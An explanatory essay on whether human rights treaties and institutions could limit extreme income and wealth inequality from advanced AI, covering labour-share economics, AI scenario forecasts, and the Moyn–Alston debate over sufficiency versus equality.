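# Can human rights institutions limit extreme inequality from advanced AI?

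## What human rights institutions are and what powers they have

Human rights law consists of the treaties, constitutions and court rulings that require governments to provide every person with certain things, such as a fair trial, a vote or a basic education. Human rights institutions are the courts, committees and offices that interpret this law and press governments to follow it. Governments created most of the international law and institutions after the Second World War, mainly with abuses by states in mind. Advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work about as well as people or better, raises a different problem because it could shift income from workers to the owners of capital and give a few firms and people great political power. Whether human rights institutions could limit these effects depends on what states have promised and who can hold them to it.

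### The Declaration and the two Covenants

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948. Articles 3 to 21 cover civil and political rights, including a right to property, and articles 22 to 28 cover economic, social and cultural rights. The Declaration is not a treaty and does not directly bind anyone. But according to a United Nations guide to the treaty system (2012), some of the Declaration's rules, such as the bans on torture and racial discrimination, have become customary law, which means states have come to treat them as binding through long practice.

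States meant to follow the Declaration with a single binding treaty, but after long discussion the UN General Assembly asked for two, and it adopted both in December 1966. One, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, covers rights such as voting and a fair trial. The other is the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), which lawyers call ICESCR or simply "the Covenant". ICESCR contains social rights, meaning rights to things like food, housing, health care, education, work and social security. Neither treaty includes the right to property.

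A treaty binds only the states that join it. A government signals its intention to join by signing, and takes on a legal duty when it ratifies. Ratifying commits it to domestic laws and measures compatible with the treaty, according to *International human rights law* by the aid organization Diakonia. The government also agrees to report on its progress, which under the Covenant means within two years and then about every five years. By September 2024 the Covenant had 172 member states, according to the *Report on the seventy-fifth and seventy-sixth sessions* (2025) by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The Committee's 18 independent experts monitor how states apply the Covenant.

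The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have each ratified only one of the two Covenants. The United States ratified the Covenant on civil and political rights in 1992, but it is not among the 172 states that have joined the Covenant on social rights, which it signed in October 1977. An encyclopedia entry, *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, written when 148 states had joined, describes US ratification as unlikely for the foreseeable future. China ratified the Covenant on social rights in 2001 but has only signed the one on civil and political rights.

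### What the key articles promise

Under Article 2(1) of the Covenant, each state undertakes to take steps, "to the maximum of its available resources", towards fully achieving all the social rights in the Covenant over time. The article sets no amount or deadline. In its *FAQs on the UN Tax Convention, international taxation and human rights*, the Center for Economic and Social Rights, an advocacy group, interprets the phrase as a duty to raise money as well as spend it, and regards progressive taxation as essential to fulfilling that duty.

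Under article 2(2), states guarantee the rights without discrimination on grounds that include race, sex, religion, national or social origin, birth and property. A state that turned people away from its hospitals because they owned nothing would clearly face a credible claim of discrimination based on property, but the article does not limit how much more one person may own than another.

Article 9, a single sentence, recognizes everyone's right to social security, including social insurance. This right would matter if AI replaced much paid work because it applies whether or not people earn wages, but the article sets no level of benefit. Article 11 goes further, covering an adequate standard of living, including food, clothing and housing, and "the continuous improvement of living conditions". Article 15(1)(b) recognizes the right of everyone "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress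 and its applications". AI is surely such an application, but the wording does not specify which benefits people must receive. A government could claim to honour this right by making a useful chatbot cheap or by giving citizens part of the profits from automation.

The main provision on political power is article 25 of the civil and political Covenant. It provides that every citizen may take part in public affairs, directly or through representatives; vote and stand in genuine periodic elections with equal suffrage; and have access to public service on equal terms (ElectionAccess, *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*). The Human Rights Committee, the expert body for that treaty, has added that states must take the measures needed for citizens to have "an effective opportunity" to enjoy these rights (Carter Center, *General Comment No. 25*), so a formal right to vote is not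 enough. It is harder to say how much private money in politics would make that opportunity ineffective, and article 25 does not mention money.

### How the duties work: the example of housing

The expert committees have added detail to these short articles in "general comments", their published interpretations of a treaty. In a comment on the right to food, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1999) said that every human right obliges a state to respect, protect and fulfil it.

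For example, to respect the right to housing, a state must not itself drive people from their homes. The Committee's comment on housing, in the United Nations' *Compilation of General Comments and General Recommendations* (2008), allows forced evictions only in the most exceptional circumstances. To protect the right, the state must restrain other people and companies, such as landlords who raise rents unreasonably or refuse tenants because of their race. To fulfil it, the state must help people who cannot afford a home through subsidies and housing finance, and provide housing directly where that is the only way.

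Private companies, including AI developers, do not ratify human rights treaties, so this law reaches them mainly through states' duty to protect. Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* that some UN guidelines ask businesses to respect human rights, but formal legal obligations still fall primarily on states, including the obligation to make private actors respect rights.

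The Committee says an adequate home must have legal security against eviction, services such as water and sanitation, a cost that leaves money for other basic needs, and protection from cold and damp. It must also be open to disadvantaged groups, within reach of work and schools, and suited to its residents' culture. No government could give everyone such a home at once, so governments have a duty of progressive realization, which means moving towards full social rights over time, as resources allow.

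The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 3* (1990) limits how slowly a state may fulfil Covenant rights. The state must begin within a reasonably short time of joining the Covenant, take steps that are "deliberate, concrete and targeted", and move as quickly and effectively as it can. It must fully justify any deliberate step backwards, such as abolishing a rent subsidy that many people depend on, taking into account all the Covenant rights and all the resources it could have used. Other duties apply immediately. A state may not discriminate in housing while it waits for the money to build more, and it must find out how many people are homeless or badly housed.

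The Committee says every state must ensure, as a priority, a basic level of each social right, known as the minimum core. If any significant number of people lack basic shelter, essential food, primary health care or the most basic education, the state is on the face of it in breach. A state that attributes this to a lack of resources must show that it made every effort to use all the resources at its disposal to meet these needs first. The Committee gave no figure for "significant". The term "minimum core" does not appear in the Covenant, but the Committee inferred the obligation, arguing that the Covenant would lose most of its purpose without it.

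Suppose automation doubles a country's national income while hundreds of thousands of people lose their jobs, fall behind on rent and end up living in tents. The government would be in breach of its duty to house them, and it could hardly claim that it lacked the money. To comply, it would have to provide decent shelter at first and adequate housing as soon as it could. It could pay for this by taxing the owners of the new machines, borrowing, or cutting its defence budget.

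### Who can enforce the promises

| Institution | Who sits on it | What it can issue | Whom that binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| National courts | Judges, under each country's own rules | Judgments, injunctions, orders for compensation | The government and private parties before the court |
| Regional courts in Europe, the Americas and Africa | Judges whom states or a regional assembly elect | Judgments on complaints against states | States that have accepted the court's jurisdiction |
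| UN treaty bodies, including the Committee | Independent experts whom states nominate and elect, usually for four years | General comments, recommendations to each state, views on individual complaints | Nobody, formally |
| UN Human Rights Council | 47 states, which the General Assembly elects | Resolutions, inquiries, reviews of each state by other states | Nobody, formally |
| Special rapporteurs | Individual experts whom the Council appoints | Reports on a country or a theme | Nobody |
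| UN human rights office | UN staff under a High Commissioner | Reports, guidance, support for the other UN bodies | Nobody |

National courts have the strongest tools, but in many countries judges can use them for social rights only if the constitution or a statute makes those rights part of national law. The Committee has listed provisions of the Covenant that courts in many countries could apply immediately, including equal pay, trade union rights and free primary education. Articles 9, 11 and 15(1)(b) are not on the list, but this does not prevent courts from enforcing them. For housing, the Committee suggested injunctions against planned evictions, compensation after illegal ones, complaints about rents and unhealthy conditions, and in some countries class actions where homelessness has risen sharply. All of these remedies are for people who lack something or are about to lose it.

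A person must normally have tried the remedies at home before complaining to a regional court, unless these would be useless or unreasonably slow, as the London School of Economics explains in *International Human Rights Law*. Neither the United States nor China falls under any regional human rights court. International complaint procedures start only when somebody files a complaint. According to the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, their immediate purpose is to remedy a possible violation in that particular case, though the wider hope is that the state will change its law. This matters for inequality because a tenant facing eviction can bring such a case, but it is much less clear who could bring one over a tenfold rise in the country's largest fortunes.

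A treaty body is a committee of experts that monitors one UN human rights treaty. Its main work is to review the reports that states send in, so it can act without waiting for a complaint. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights does this work too, although it is not strictly a treaty body, since the UN's Economic and Social Council created it in 1985 and the Covenant does not mention it. Its members read a state's report along with information from other UN agencies and campaign groups, send written questions, question a government delegation in Geneva, and then publish their conclusions. This lets them raise a whole tax system or housing policy, which a court hearing one family's case may have no occasion to do. They can also hear individual complaints, but only against states that have joined a separate treaty, the Optional Protocol of 2008. Twenty-nine states had joined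 by September 2024.

The Human Rights Council is a political body whose member governments judge other governments. The special rapporteurs it appoints are independent of those governments. The UN human rights office publishes guidance and provides staff to support the treaty bodies. None of the three can order a state to do anything.

A state that has ratified the Covenant is bound by it, but may lawfully reject the Committee's interpretation of it. Thais and colleagues point out that lawyers and officials routinely cite general comments, rapporteurs' reports and the Council's reviews in litigation, policy and companies' checks on their own conduct. If a national judge adopts a general comment in a ruling, the ruling binds even though the comment did not. The UN bodies probably have most of their practical force indirectly, through uses like these, or through embarrassment.

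### Floors, ceilings and three tests

A floor is a minimum of goods and services that everyone is guaranteed. A ceiling is any limit on how much the richest may have, in absolute terms or relative to others. Discussions of "inequality" can easily blur the two. If the poorest household's income rises from $10,000 to $20,000 while the richest household's rises from $10 million to $10 billion, the floor doubles, but the ratio between top and bottom grows from 1,000 to 500,000.

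That ratio measures vertical inequality, the gap between richer and poorer people regardless of group. Horizontal inequality is a gap between groups, such as those defined by sex, race or disability. A country could have extreme vertical inequality but no gap between the sexes if women and men held equal numbers of the billion-dollar fortunes and equal numbers of the poorest jobs. The grounds listed in article 2(2) mostly describe groups, so they fit horizontal inequality far better.

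The basic texts contain only hints about vertical inequality. The Committee regards the Covenant as neutral between capitalist, socialist and mixed economies, provided that the system is democratic and respects all human rights, so the Covenant neither generally prohibits a ceiling on such inequality nor requires one. The Committee comes a little closer to the issue in its comment on housing in the United Nations compilation, where it wrote that states should not design policies to benefit already advantaged groups at the expense of others. This would rule out a tax break for landlords funded by cuts in rent subsidies, but probably not a fortune that grew, without special favour from the state, because its owner's software replaced a million workers.

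A human rights institution might achieve one of three outcomes without achieving the others. It might prevent destitution, so that people who can no longer earn a living still have food, a home, health care and some income. It might narrow the wealth gap, so that the richest hold a smaller share of all wealth than they otherwise would. Or it might stop private wealth from capturing the state, so that governments still sometimes pass laws that most citizens want and the largest owners oppose. Each outcome has to be compared with what the same government would have done without the institution, so the relevant cases are those in which the government would rather not house the poor or tax the rich.

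## How advanced AI could concentrate income and wealth

Economists divide a country's income into a labour share, which people receive for their work, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of assets such as machines, buildings, software and company shares. The capital share in rich countries has historically ranged from 20% to 40%, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel. Most people live mainly on wages, while a small minority own most of the capital.

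When a company replaces a clerk with software, it stops paying the clerk's wage, and part of that money goes to whoever owns the software, the chips and the data centre. The rest goes to the company's shareholders as profit or to its customers as lower prices. If advanced AI replaced workers this way across the whole economy, the capital share (the share of national income that goes to owners of capital) would rise, and people's incomes would depend much more on what they own.

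### How easily machines replace workers

A production function is a formula for the output an economy can make from its capital and labour. A standard one is

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets capital's weight in production. The number r, which is at most 1, measures how easily capital can replace labour. Lorries and drivers have an r below 0, because a firm with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh lorry. Self-driving lorries would raise r. At r = 1, the firm could keep replacing drivers with lorries at the same rate until it had no drivers left.

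If markets are competitive, each unit of capital earns what one more unit would add to output, which is a(Y/K)^(1−r). Multiplying by K gives all the income from capital, and dividing by Y then gives the capital share, a(K/Y)^r. Writing out Y turns this into

capital share = a / [a + (1 − a)(L/K)^r]

Suppose machines multiply while the number of workers stays the same, so that L/K shrinks towards 0. If r is above 0, (L/K)^r shrinks towards 0 as well, and the capital share approaches a/a, or 100%. If r is below 0, (L/K)^r grows without limit and the capital share falls towards 0 instead. In the borderline case of r = 0, the share stays at a. With a = 0.4 and capital per worker starting at 1, the capital share changes like this:

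| Capital per worker | r = −0.5 | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 6% | 40% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 40% | 98.5% |

Wages can rise even when labour's share of income falls. In the right-hand column, a hundredfold increase in capital per worker raises output per worker about 21-fold and wages about 4.6-fold, while the labour share drops from 60% to 13%. The review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) explains that as long as r is below 1, plentiful machines still make workers somewhat more productive.

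They also describe how wages could fall. If robots become efficient enough to run some businesses alone, investors may move money from the equipment that workers use into robots. In their example, equipment earns a third of the income in the businesses that still employ people, and wages rise only if workers' productivity grows more than half as fast as the robots' efficiency.

Economists mostly agree that r has not been above 0. Trammell and Korinek put it at 0 or below today, and Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. The prediction of a capital share near 100% therefore depends on AI changing r, and past data cannot show whether it will. *AI and jobs* (2025), a survey of the research, adds that a single figure for the whole economy combines too many kinds of capital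 to be informative about AI, and that treating labour as one input hides why some workers gain from a technology while others lose.

### A country of 100 workers

Suppose 100 equally paid workers produce an output of 100, and the labour share is 60%. Each worker earns 0.6. One of them also owns 40% of the country's capital, so she receives 16 of the 40 that goes to capital. With her wage, she has 16.6% of all income.

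AI then raises output to 1,000 and cuts the labour share to 10%. Wages now total 100, or 1.0 each, two-thirds more than before. The owner receives 40% of the 900 that goes to capital, which is 360. Her wage brings her income to 361, or 36.1% of all income. A worker who owns nothing is better off than before, but the owner's income has risen from about 28 times the worker's to 361 times.

Vertical inequality grew this much even though the owner's share of the country's capital stayed at 40%. The gain for ordinary workers is less secure than hers, because wages would have fallen if the labour share had dropped below 6%.

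Saving could then make ownership more concentrated. Suppose the owner saves half of her 360 in capital income, other owners save a fifth of their 540, and nobody saves from wages. She would add 180 to the country's capital and they would add 108, so she would own 62.5% of the new capital. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021) argues that automation raises inequality through capital income as well as pay.

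### Who owns the capital now

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022.

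If all income came from capital and every asset earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for US incomes would rise to about 0.75. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the actual figure to be higher than 0.75, because poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, and the return on a cheap house doesn't rise when robots improve. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are also private, so ordinary savers can rarely invest in them. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today.

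They forecast that, without strong redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest when machines took over, or to their heirs. This forecast depends on rich people continuing to save more and earn higher returns than everyone else, and on nothing breaking up their fortunes. The ownership figures are much firmer evidence, and are enough to show that if capital's share of income rose, the gains would go first to a small part of the population.

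### Forecasts of the labour share

The UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists and other experts in 2025 to assess the evidence on AI. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) calls the distribution of AI's gains "the unresolved core question". The studies the panel reviewed also disagree widely about the size of those gains. At the low end, AI raises productivity by less than 1% over ten years. At the high end, machines take over all work, output rises roughly tenfold and wages fall sharply. In that scenario, the share of income that goes to workers drops from about 60% towards zero once machines do more than about 80% of tasks.

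The high-end scenario comes from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which assumes that the fraction of tasks only people can do falls to zero over either 20 years or 5. In both versions wages collapse before automation is complete, and in the faster one this takes about three years. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) attributes falling wages to automation moving faster than investment. Automation pushes wages down by crowding workers into the remaining tasks, while new equipment for those tasks pushes wages up. Wages could recover later if some tasks turned out to be very hard to automate.

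*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), produced for an institute belonging to the AI developer Anthropic, models the US economy up to 2030. It assumes values for how many tasks AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it saves, how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one, and how many new tasks appear for people. In the model, AI is used only in office and professional work, and displaced workers have to search for other jobs.

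The labour share falls in this model without r rising above 0 for the economy as a whole. When software takes over the checking of contracts, all the wages that firms paid for that work move to capital, even if the software is barely cheaper than the lawyers. The results for 2030 are:

| | No AI | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
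| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Total income from labour, compared with no AI | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total income from capital, compared with no AI | – | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

These figures imply that capital owners receive about three-quarters of the extra income in the modest scenario, nine-tenths in the substantial one and 99% in the extreme one. In the substantial scenario, the labour share falls by four percentage points, nearly as much as it fell in the US over the four decades after 1980.

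The economists gave no probabilities for the three scenarios. AI does 4% of the economy's work by 2030 in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one, so even the extreme scenario falls well short of advanced AI. They also left out rapid progress in robots and did not model which households own the capital.

### What has happened to jobs and pay

Labour's share of global income fell from 61% in 1980 to 53% in 2025, according to figures from the *World Inequality Report 2026* cited by GIGA (2026), a German research institute. GIGA attributes the fall to globalization, financial liberalization, technology and workers' weaker bargaining power. Most of the decline came before today's AI, so it is poor evidence of AI's effects, but it shows that the labour share can fall for decades without governments reversing it.

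The evidence on jobs is mixed. The United Nations panel reports that employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel attributes the difference to the two countries' institutions. Age may also explain part of it, because the US payroll study behind the 15% figure found that older workers were largely unaffected.

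GIGA also describes a study of CVs and job advertisements from nearly 285,000 US firms, which similarly found that firms that adopted generative AI sharply reduced junior hiring but kept or expanded senior roles. However, companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts, and the UN panel warns that some blame AI for layoffs that had other causes.

The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI could replace workers, regardless of whether employers have replaced them yet. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

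This is the strongest sign that AI is becoming a close substitute for at least some kinds of work. The test covers only projects that people can do remotely on a computer, and a high score does not show that clients have stopped hiring freelancers or now pay them less. Korinek and colleagues point out that the small effects in national statistics so far could mean either that AI is a technology of modest importance or that a much larger change is just starting.

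### Poorer countries and the tax base

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had many workers whom better equipment could quickly make more productive. If machines can do the work alone, a large workforce will no longer attract investment in equipment, and Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up growth to slow or end. Oil or minerals would help poor countries only a little, since natural resources account for about 5% of world income.

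*The Next Great Divergence*, a December 2025 report from the UN Development Programme, warns of rising inequality between countries because they start from such different positions. In some rich countries, two in three people already use AI tools, compared with about 5% in many poor ones. Nearly 70% of the world's 1.2 billion users nevertheless live in developing countries, but using a chatbot doesn't give them a share in the company that runs it. According to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%.

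The Philippines shows how AI could move income out of a country. Outsourced business services, such as call centres, provide about 7.4% of its output, and GIGA reports that AI is more likely to replace than to help many call-centre workers. If a foreign company's software took over their calls, workers in the Philippines would lose those wages and much of the profit would go abroad.

The government would also collect a smaller share of output in tax. Suppose the country of 100 workers taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%. Before AI it collects 24, or 24% of output. Afterwards it collects 165, but that is only 16.5% of output. If output had risen only to 120, with the same 10% labour share, revenue would have fallen to 19.8 while more people needed help. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the economy would be much richer and unemployment would have tripled, but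 a tax on wages alone would raise almost no extra revenue.

Trammell and Patel note that governments already tax capital more lightly than wages, probably because owners can move it abroad more easily. Many countries also have little social protection. According to International Labour Organization figures cited by GIGA, only 18% of unemployed people worldwide receive unemployment benefits, and fewer than 8% do in sub-Saharan Africa. A poor country could therefore lose wages and tax revenue before it had a working social security system.

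### Reasons to expect less inequality

AI should make many goods and services cheaper, which would help poor people even if their share of income fell. The models include much of this benefit because they measure wages by what they can buy. But Korinek and colleagues leave out the value of AI that people use at home. A free AI tutor or legal adviser is worth more to a family that could never afford a human one than to a family that already employs both. Access to some services could therefore become more equal even as incomes became less equal. But cheap software would do little to lower rents in cities where land is scarce.

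Competition could also pass the gains on to workers and customers. If firms can easily build more machines, the return on capital falls back to its usual level, and in standard models the whole productivity gain then goes to wages. In the substantial scenario, wages would end up about 5.5% higher than without AI, instead of about 2%. This is a serious objection to forecasts of stagnant pay, at least while some work still needs people, but a weaker one to forecasts of inequality. Korinek and colleagues' formula implies that the labour share would still fall to roughly 57%, because more capital would be earning the usual return.

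The markets for AI's main inputs are currently not very competitive. At several steps in the supply chain for advanced AI, including AI chip design, a single company has at least 80% of the world market, according to the United Nations panel. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, limit what the owners of closed models can charge. Open-weight models also appeal to countries that do not want to depend on a foreign supplier, because their developers cannot withdraw them after release. These models still need chips and electricity to run, so they probably reduce the profits of AI developers more than those of chip makers and data centres.

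AI may also narrow the gaps between workers. The panel cites studies in which AI reduced differences in skill among people doing the same task, as might happen when it gives a new employee advice that once required years of experience. The effect on pay is less certain. Korinek and colleagues mention research in which automating the simple parts of a job raises the wage for the remaining work, while automating the expert parts lowers it. A tool that lets beginners do expert work could therefore make pay more equal by lowering experts' pay.

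Much of the work that AI can now do is well paid. In the extreme scenario, wages in office and professional jobs end up 11.5% lower than without AI, while other workers earn 33.6% more. The pay gap between an electrician and a lawyer could narrow even as both fell behind a large shareholder. New kinds of work may also appear. About 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. But according to estimates that Korinek and colleagues use, new tasks kept pace with automated ones only until the late 1980s, and since then about half as many tasks have been created as automated.

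Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies most directly to Trammell and Patel. He accepts that AI could plausibly raise capital's share of income, but he doubts that it would reach 100%. People stop adding to capital when it earns less than the return they require for delaying consumption, perhaps 3% to 5% a year after depreciation. Land or energy could become scarce and push returns down to that level. Rapid progress would also make last year's chips and models obsolete, so owners would have to spend more to replace them.

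He thinks the capital share might settle at 60%, 70% or 80%. This is a good reason to doubt that a few families would end up owning almost everything. But even at 70%, the owner in the country of 100 workers would receive 28.3% of all income, up from 16.6% before AI.

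## The argument that human rights set a minimum and leave the gap alone

A country could become as unequal as these forecasts suggest and still provide everyone with food, a home, health care and a vote. Samuel Moyn, a historian and law professor at Yale, argues that human rights law would not forbid such inequality. He makes this argument in the article *A Powerless Companion* (2014), the book *Not Enough* (2018) and several essays. Much of the later debate about human rights and inequality consists of replies to him.

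Moyn makes three independent claims. His legal claim is that human rights law sets a minimum but no maximum. His historical claim is that from the 1970s onwards, human rights campaigners pursued sufficiency (everyone having enough) and gave up on material equality. His causal claim is that human rights did nothing to stop the free-market policies, such as privatization and welfare cuts, that widened the gap.

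### What the Croesus example proves

In an essay for New Humanist (2018), Moyn imagines a man, Croesus, who owns everything. Croesus gives everyone food, water, health care and even holidays, and he hates torture and police states. Nobody is destitute or persecuted, but everyone else is immeasurably poorer than Croesus. Moyn concludes that even "perfectly realised human rights" are compatible with radical inequality.

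The example challenges anyone who thinks that human rights law limits the wealth gap to name a right that Croesus violates. If each right requires only a certain amount of something, such as enough food or a fair trial, then whether a person's rights are fulfilled depends only on what that person has. Croesus's fortune could double without leaving any right unfulfilled, even if the list of such rights were longer.

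This is a point about logic, and Moyn admits that such a world is hard to imagine in practice. The example also cannot show that inequality is wrong. Moyn thinks Croesus's world is immoral, but someone who disagreed could accept the whole argument. The argument also does not imply that the law protects Croesus's fortune, since the Covenant does not generally prohibit a ceiling on wealth.

The example is less convincing about power. Moyn writes that human rights do not rule out Croesus's "absolute overlordship". But under the Covenant, the state owes people a minimum that they can claim as a right. If food and housing depend on Croesus's generosity, nobody is guaranteed them. To guarantee them, a government would need the power to take what it required from him if he changed his mind, and he would then no longer be an absolute overlord. People would also have equal votes, free speech and the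 right to form unions, all of which they could use against him. Fully realized rights therefore seem to exclude a Croesus whom nobody can overrule, though they still permit one whom the voters choose to leave alone.

### Whether equal rights mean equal shares

Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty from 2014 to 2020 and Moyn's best-known opponent, accepts part of Moyn's legal claim. Alston (2015), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights*, acknowledged that international human rights law contains no explicit right to equality. UN bodies have relied instead on bans on discrimination and on general statements such as article 1 of the Universal Declaration, under which all people are born free and equal in dignity and rights. Moyn quotes Alston's concession in OpenGlobalRights' *Human rights and the age of inequality*. Moyn reads article 1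 as promising only equal status, meaning that nobody counts as a lesser kind of person.

Other scholars find more than a minimum in the same texts. The treaties contain separate provisions on equality and non-discrimination, but MacNaughton (2013) points out in *Untangling equality and non-discrimination to promote the right to health care* that lawyers tend to treat the two as one idea. If equality has a meaning of its own, it could cover vertical inequality as well as gaps between groups. In *Equality Rights Beyond Neoliberal Constraints*, MacNaughton (2018) applies the traditional rules of treaty interpretation to the Universal Declaration and the two Covenants and identifies three ways to derive rights to economic and social equality from them.

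How far human rights limit inequality depends on what an equal right means. An equal right to health care could mean that everyone is entitled to adequate care, which is compatible with a luxurious hospital for the rich, or that everyone is entitled to equally good care, which would make such a hospital a problem. The second reading would greatly limit inequality in health, education and housing, but it would not limit wealth itself, because nobody has a human right to luxuries or to a controlling stake in an AI company.

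Interpreters of a treaty also consider how its members have behaved since joining, and states have not behaved as if they had promised to limit large fortunes. An international court is therefore unlikely to find a limit on wealth in the existing text. Benoliel, in *Economic Inequality in the Age of Human Rights*, is more cautious than MacNaughton. He agrees that human rights law developed without explicitly addressing vertical inequality, but thinks it could expand to do so. He argues that economists have not established a reliable link between inequality and growth, so governments need a reason other than efficiency to narrow the gap, and that human rights could supply one. This is a good reason to change the law, but it does not show that the law already requires governments to narrow the gap.

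The Covenant's ban on discrimination based on property, birth or social origin offers another way to address inequality. Alston criticized the Committee for doing too little to explore what these words might require. In *Inequality and Human Rights*, a review of Moyn's book in Inference, the legal scholar Katharine Young adds that recent human rights standards also forbid discrimination based on socioeconomic status, and that official bodies now ask for data by income group. These standards protect poor people from worse treatment but, like the Covenant's ban, do not limit how much the rich may own.

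### When a floor becomes a ceiling

The word "adequate" may limit inequality more than the word "equal". The Covenant promises an adequate standard of living, and what people consider adequate changes as a society gets richer. A home without electricity was normal in 1900 and would be inadequate in most countries now. *Human Rights and Economic Inequalities*, edited by MacNaughton, Frey and Porter, discusses adequacy in food, housing, education, wages and social security as a relational standard, one that depends on conditions in the surrounding society. *Not Enough*, a critical review of Moyn's book for the Kirk Center, a conservative institute, suggests that Moyn missed this reply to defenders of sufficiency, that what counts as enough seems to rise with a society's resources.

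A rising floor can limit the top, depending on how a government calculates it. Suppose that everyone must receive at least a fraction f of mean income. If the richest group makes up a fraction p of the population, everyone else receives at least f(1 − p) of all income, so

largest possible share of the richest group = 1 − f(1 − p)

A floor at half the mean would limit the richest 1% to 1 − 0.5 × 0.99, or 50.5%, of all income. This limit is loose by today's standards, since Alston reports that the richest 1% in the United States received almost 20% in 2012. The limit would matter more if AI caused most income to go to a few owners. The floor would also help people at the bottom straight away. In the country of 100 workers, it would raise the income of a worker who owned nothing from 1.0 to 5.

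A floor tied to the median, the income of the person in the middle, would have no such effect. The European Union's usual poverty threshold is 60% of the median. If AI doubled national income and all of the increase went to the richest tenth, neither the median nor the threshold would change. The Covenant does not mention either method. A court or committee could partly achieve a ceiling by defining adequacy in relation to the mean, but it would have to make that choice itself.

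### Whether equal legal rights hide inequality

Equal rights may even make inequality harder to challenge. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that equality before the law hides social inequality and also authorizes it, because the same rules seem to apply to everyone. For example, a cleaner and a billionaire have the same legal right to buy shares in an AI company, but only the billionaire can buy enough to influence it. Veitch makes this argument about law in capitalist societies generally, then applies it to AI. He predicts that regulators who rely on supposedly common values and equal treatment will end up with "legalised inequality and exploitation".

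This is a real danger, since a government could cite its citizens' equal rights as proof that its economy was fair. But Veitch provides no evidence on how much inequality AI has caused or how much of it regulation could prevent. He also holds that the law could not restrain this kind of power without giving up basic institutions such as property and legal personality, though the United States kept both while its top income tax rate was above 90% for most of the 1950s.

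Veitch mainly argues that autonomous AI systems will escape the law altogether, because judges cannot sensibly call the systems' actions legal or illegal. Even if he is right, the profits would still go to shareholders, whom governments know how to tax.

### How a wide gap can damage rights

Alston replied to Moyn in OpenGlobalRights' *Extreme inequality as the antithesis of human rights*. He called it "patent nonsense" to claim that perfectly realized rights are compatible with radical inequality. He repeated that there is no freestanding right to equality, so his objection has to rest on how inequality affects existing rights.

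His 2015 report collects the evidence. A study of 162 countries from 1980 to 2004 linked income inequality to violations of personal integrity, such as torture and political killings. Another, of 33 rich and middle-income countries, found a strong association between inequality and murder. In rich countries with wider income gaps, people whose parents had little schooling tended to have less education and weaker skills. In 35 African countries, 94% of the richest fifth of city dwellers had an improved water source, compared with 34% of the poorest fifth in rural areas.

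Not all of this evidence concerns the gap. A new well would help the families without clean water just as much if the rich stayed rich, so their problem is poverty. The health evidence is harder to classify. Alston cites findings that people's health improves with each step up the social scale, including steps well above the bottom. Being lower than others may harm people's health, or each bit of extra income may improve it slightly, regardless of what anyone else has. The studies of torture and murder concern inequality itself, but they report associations, and weak institutions could cause both inequality and violence.

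Alston's best argument is that powerful groups capture the political process and obtain laws that favour them, which widens the gap further. If great wealth always bought control of the government, nobody else's political rights would be fully realized, and Croesus's world would be impossible. Moyn could answer that a country might keep money out of its politics and leave the fortunes alone. The dispute then depends on whether any country could do that with fortunes of the size that AI might create. openDemocracy's *Who will take the lead on economic inequality, and who should?* suggests that neither man may be entirely wrong. This seems fair, because Moyn describes what is conceivable, while Alston describes what tends to happen.

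Alston considers perfect equality unachievable and arguably undesirable, and he does not object to gaps that reflect effort and talent and make society as a whole better off. He asks states to formally recognize that there are "limits of some sort" to how much inequality is compatible with equal rights. He is proposing how the law should develop, and he gives no figure for the limit. He made the proposal ten years before the Committee's 2025 statement on tax, and before the current proposals for an "extreme wealth line".

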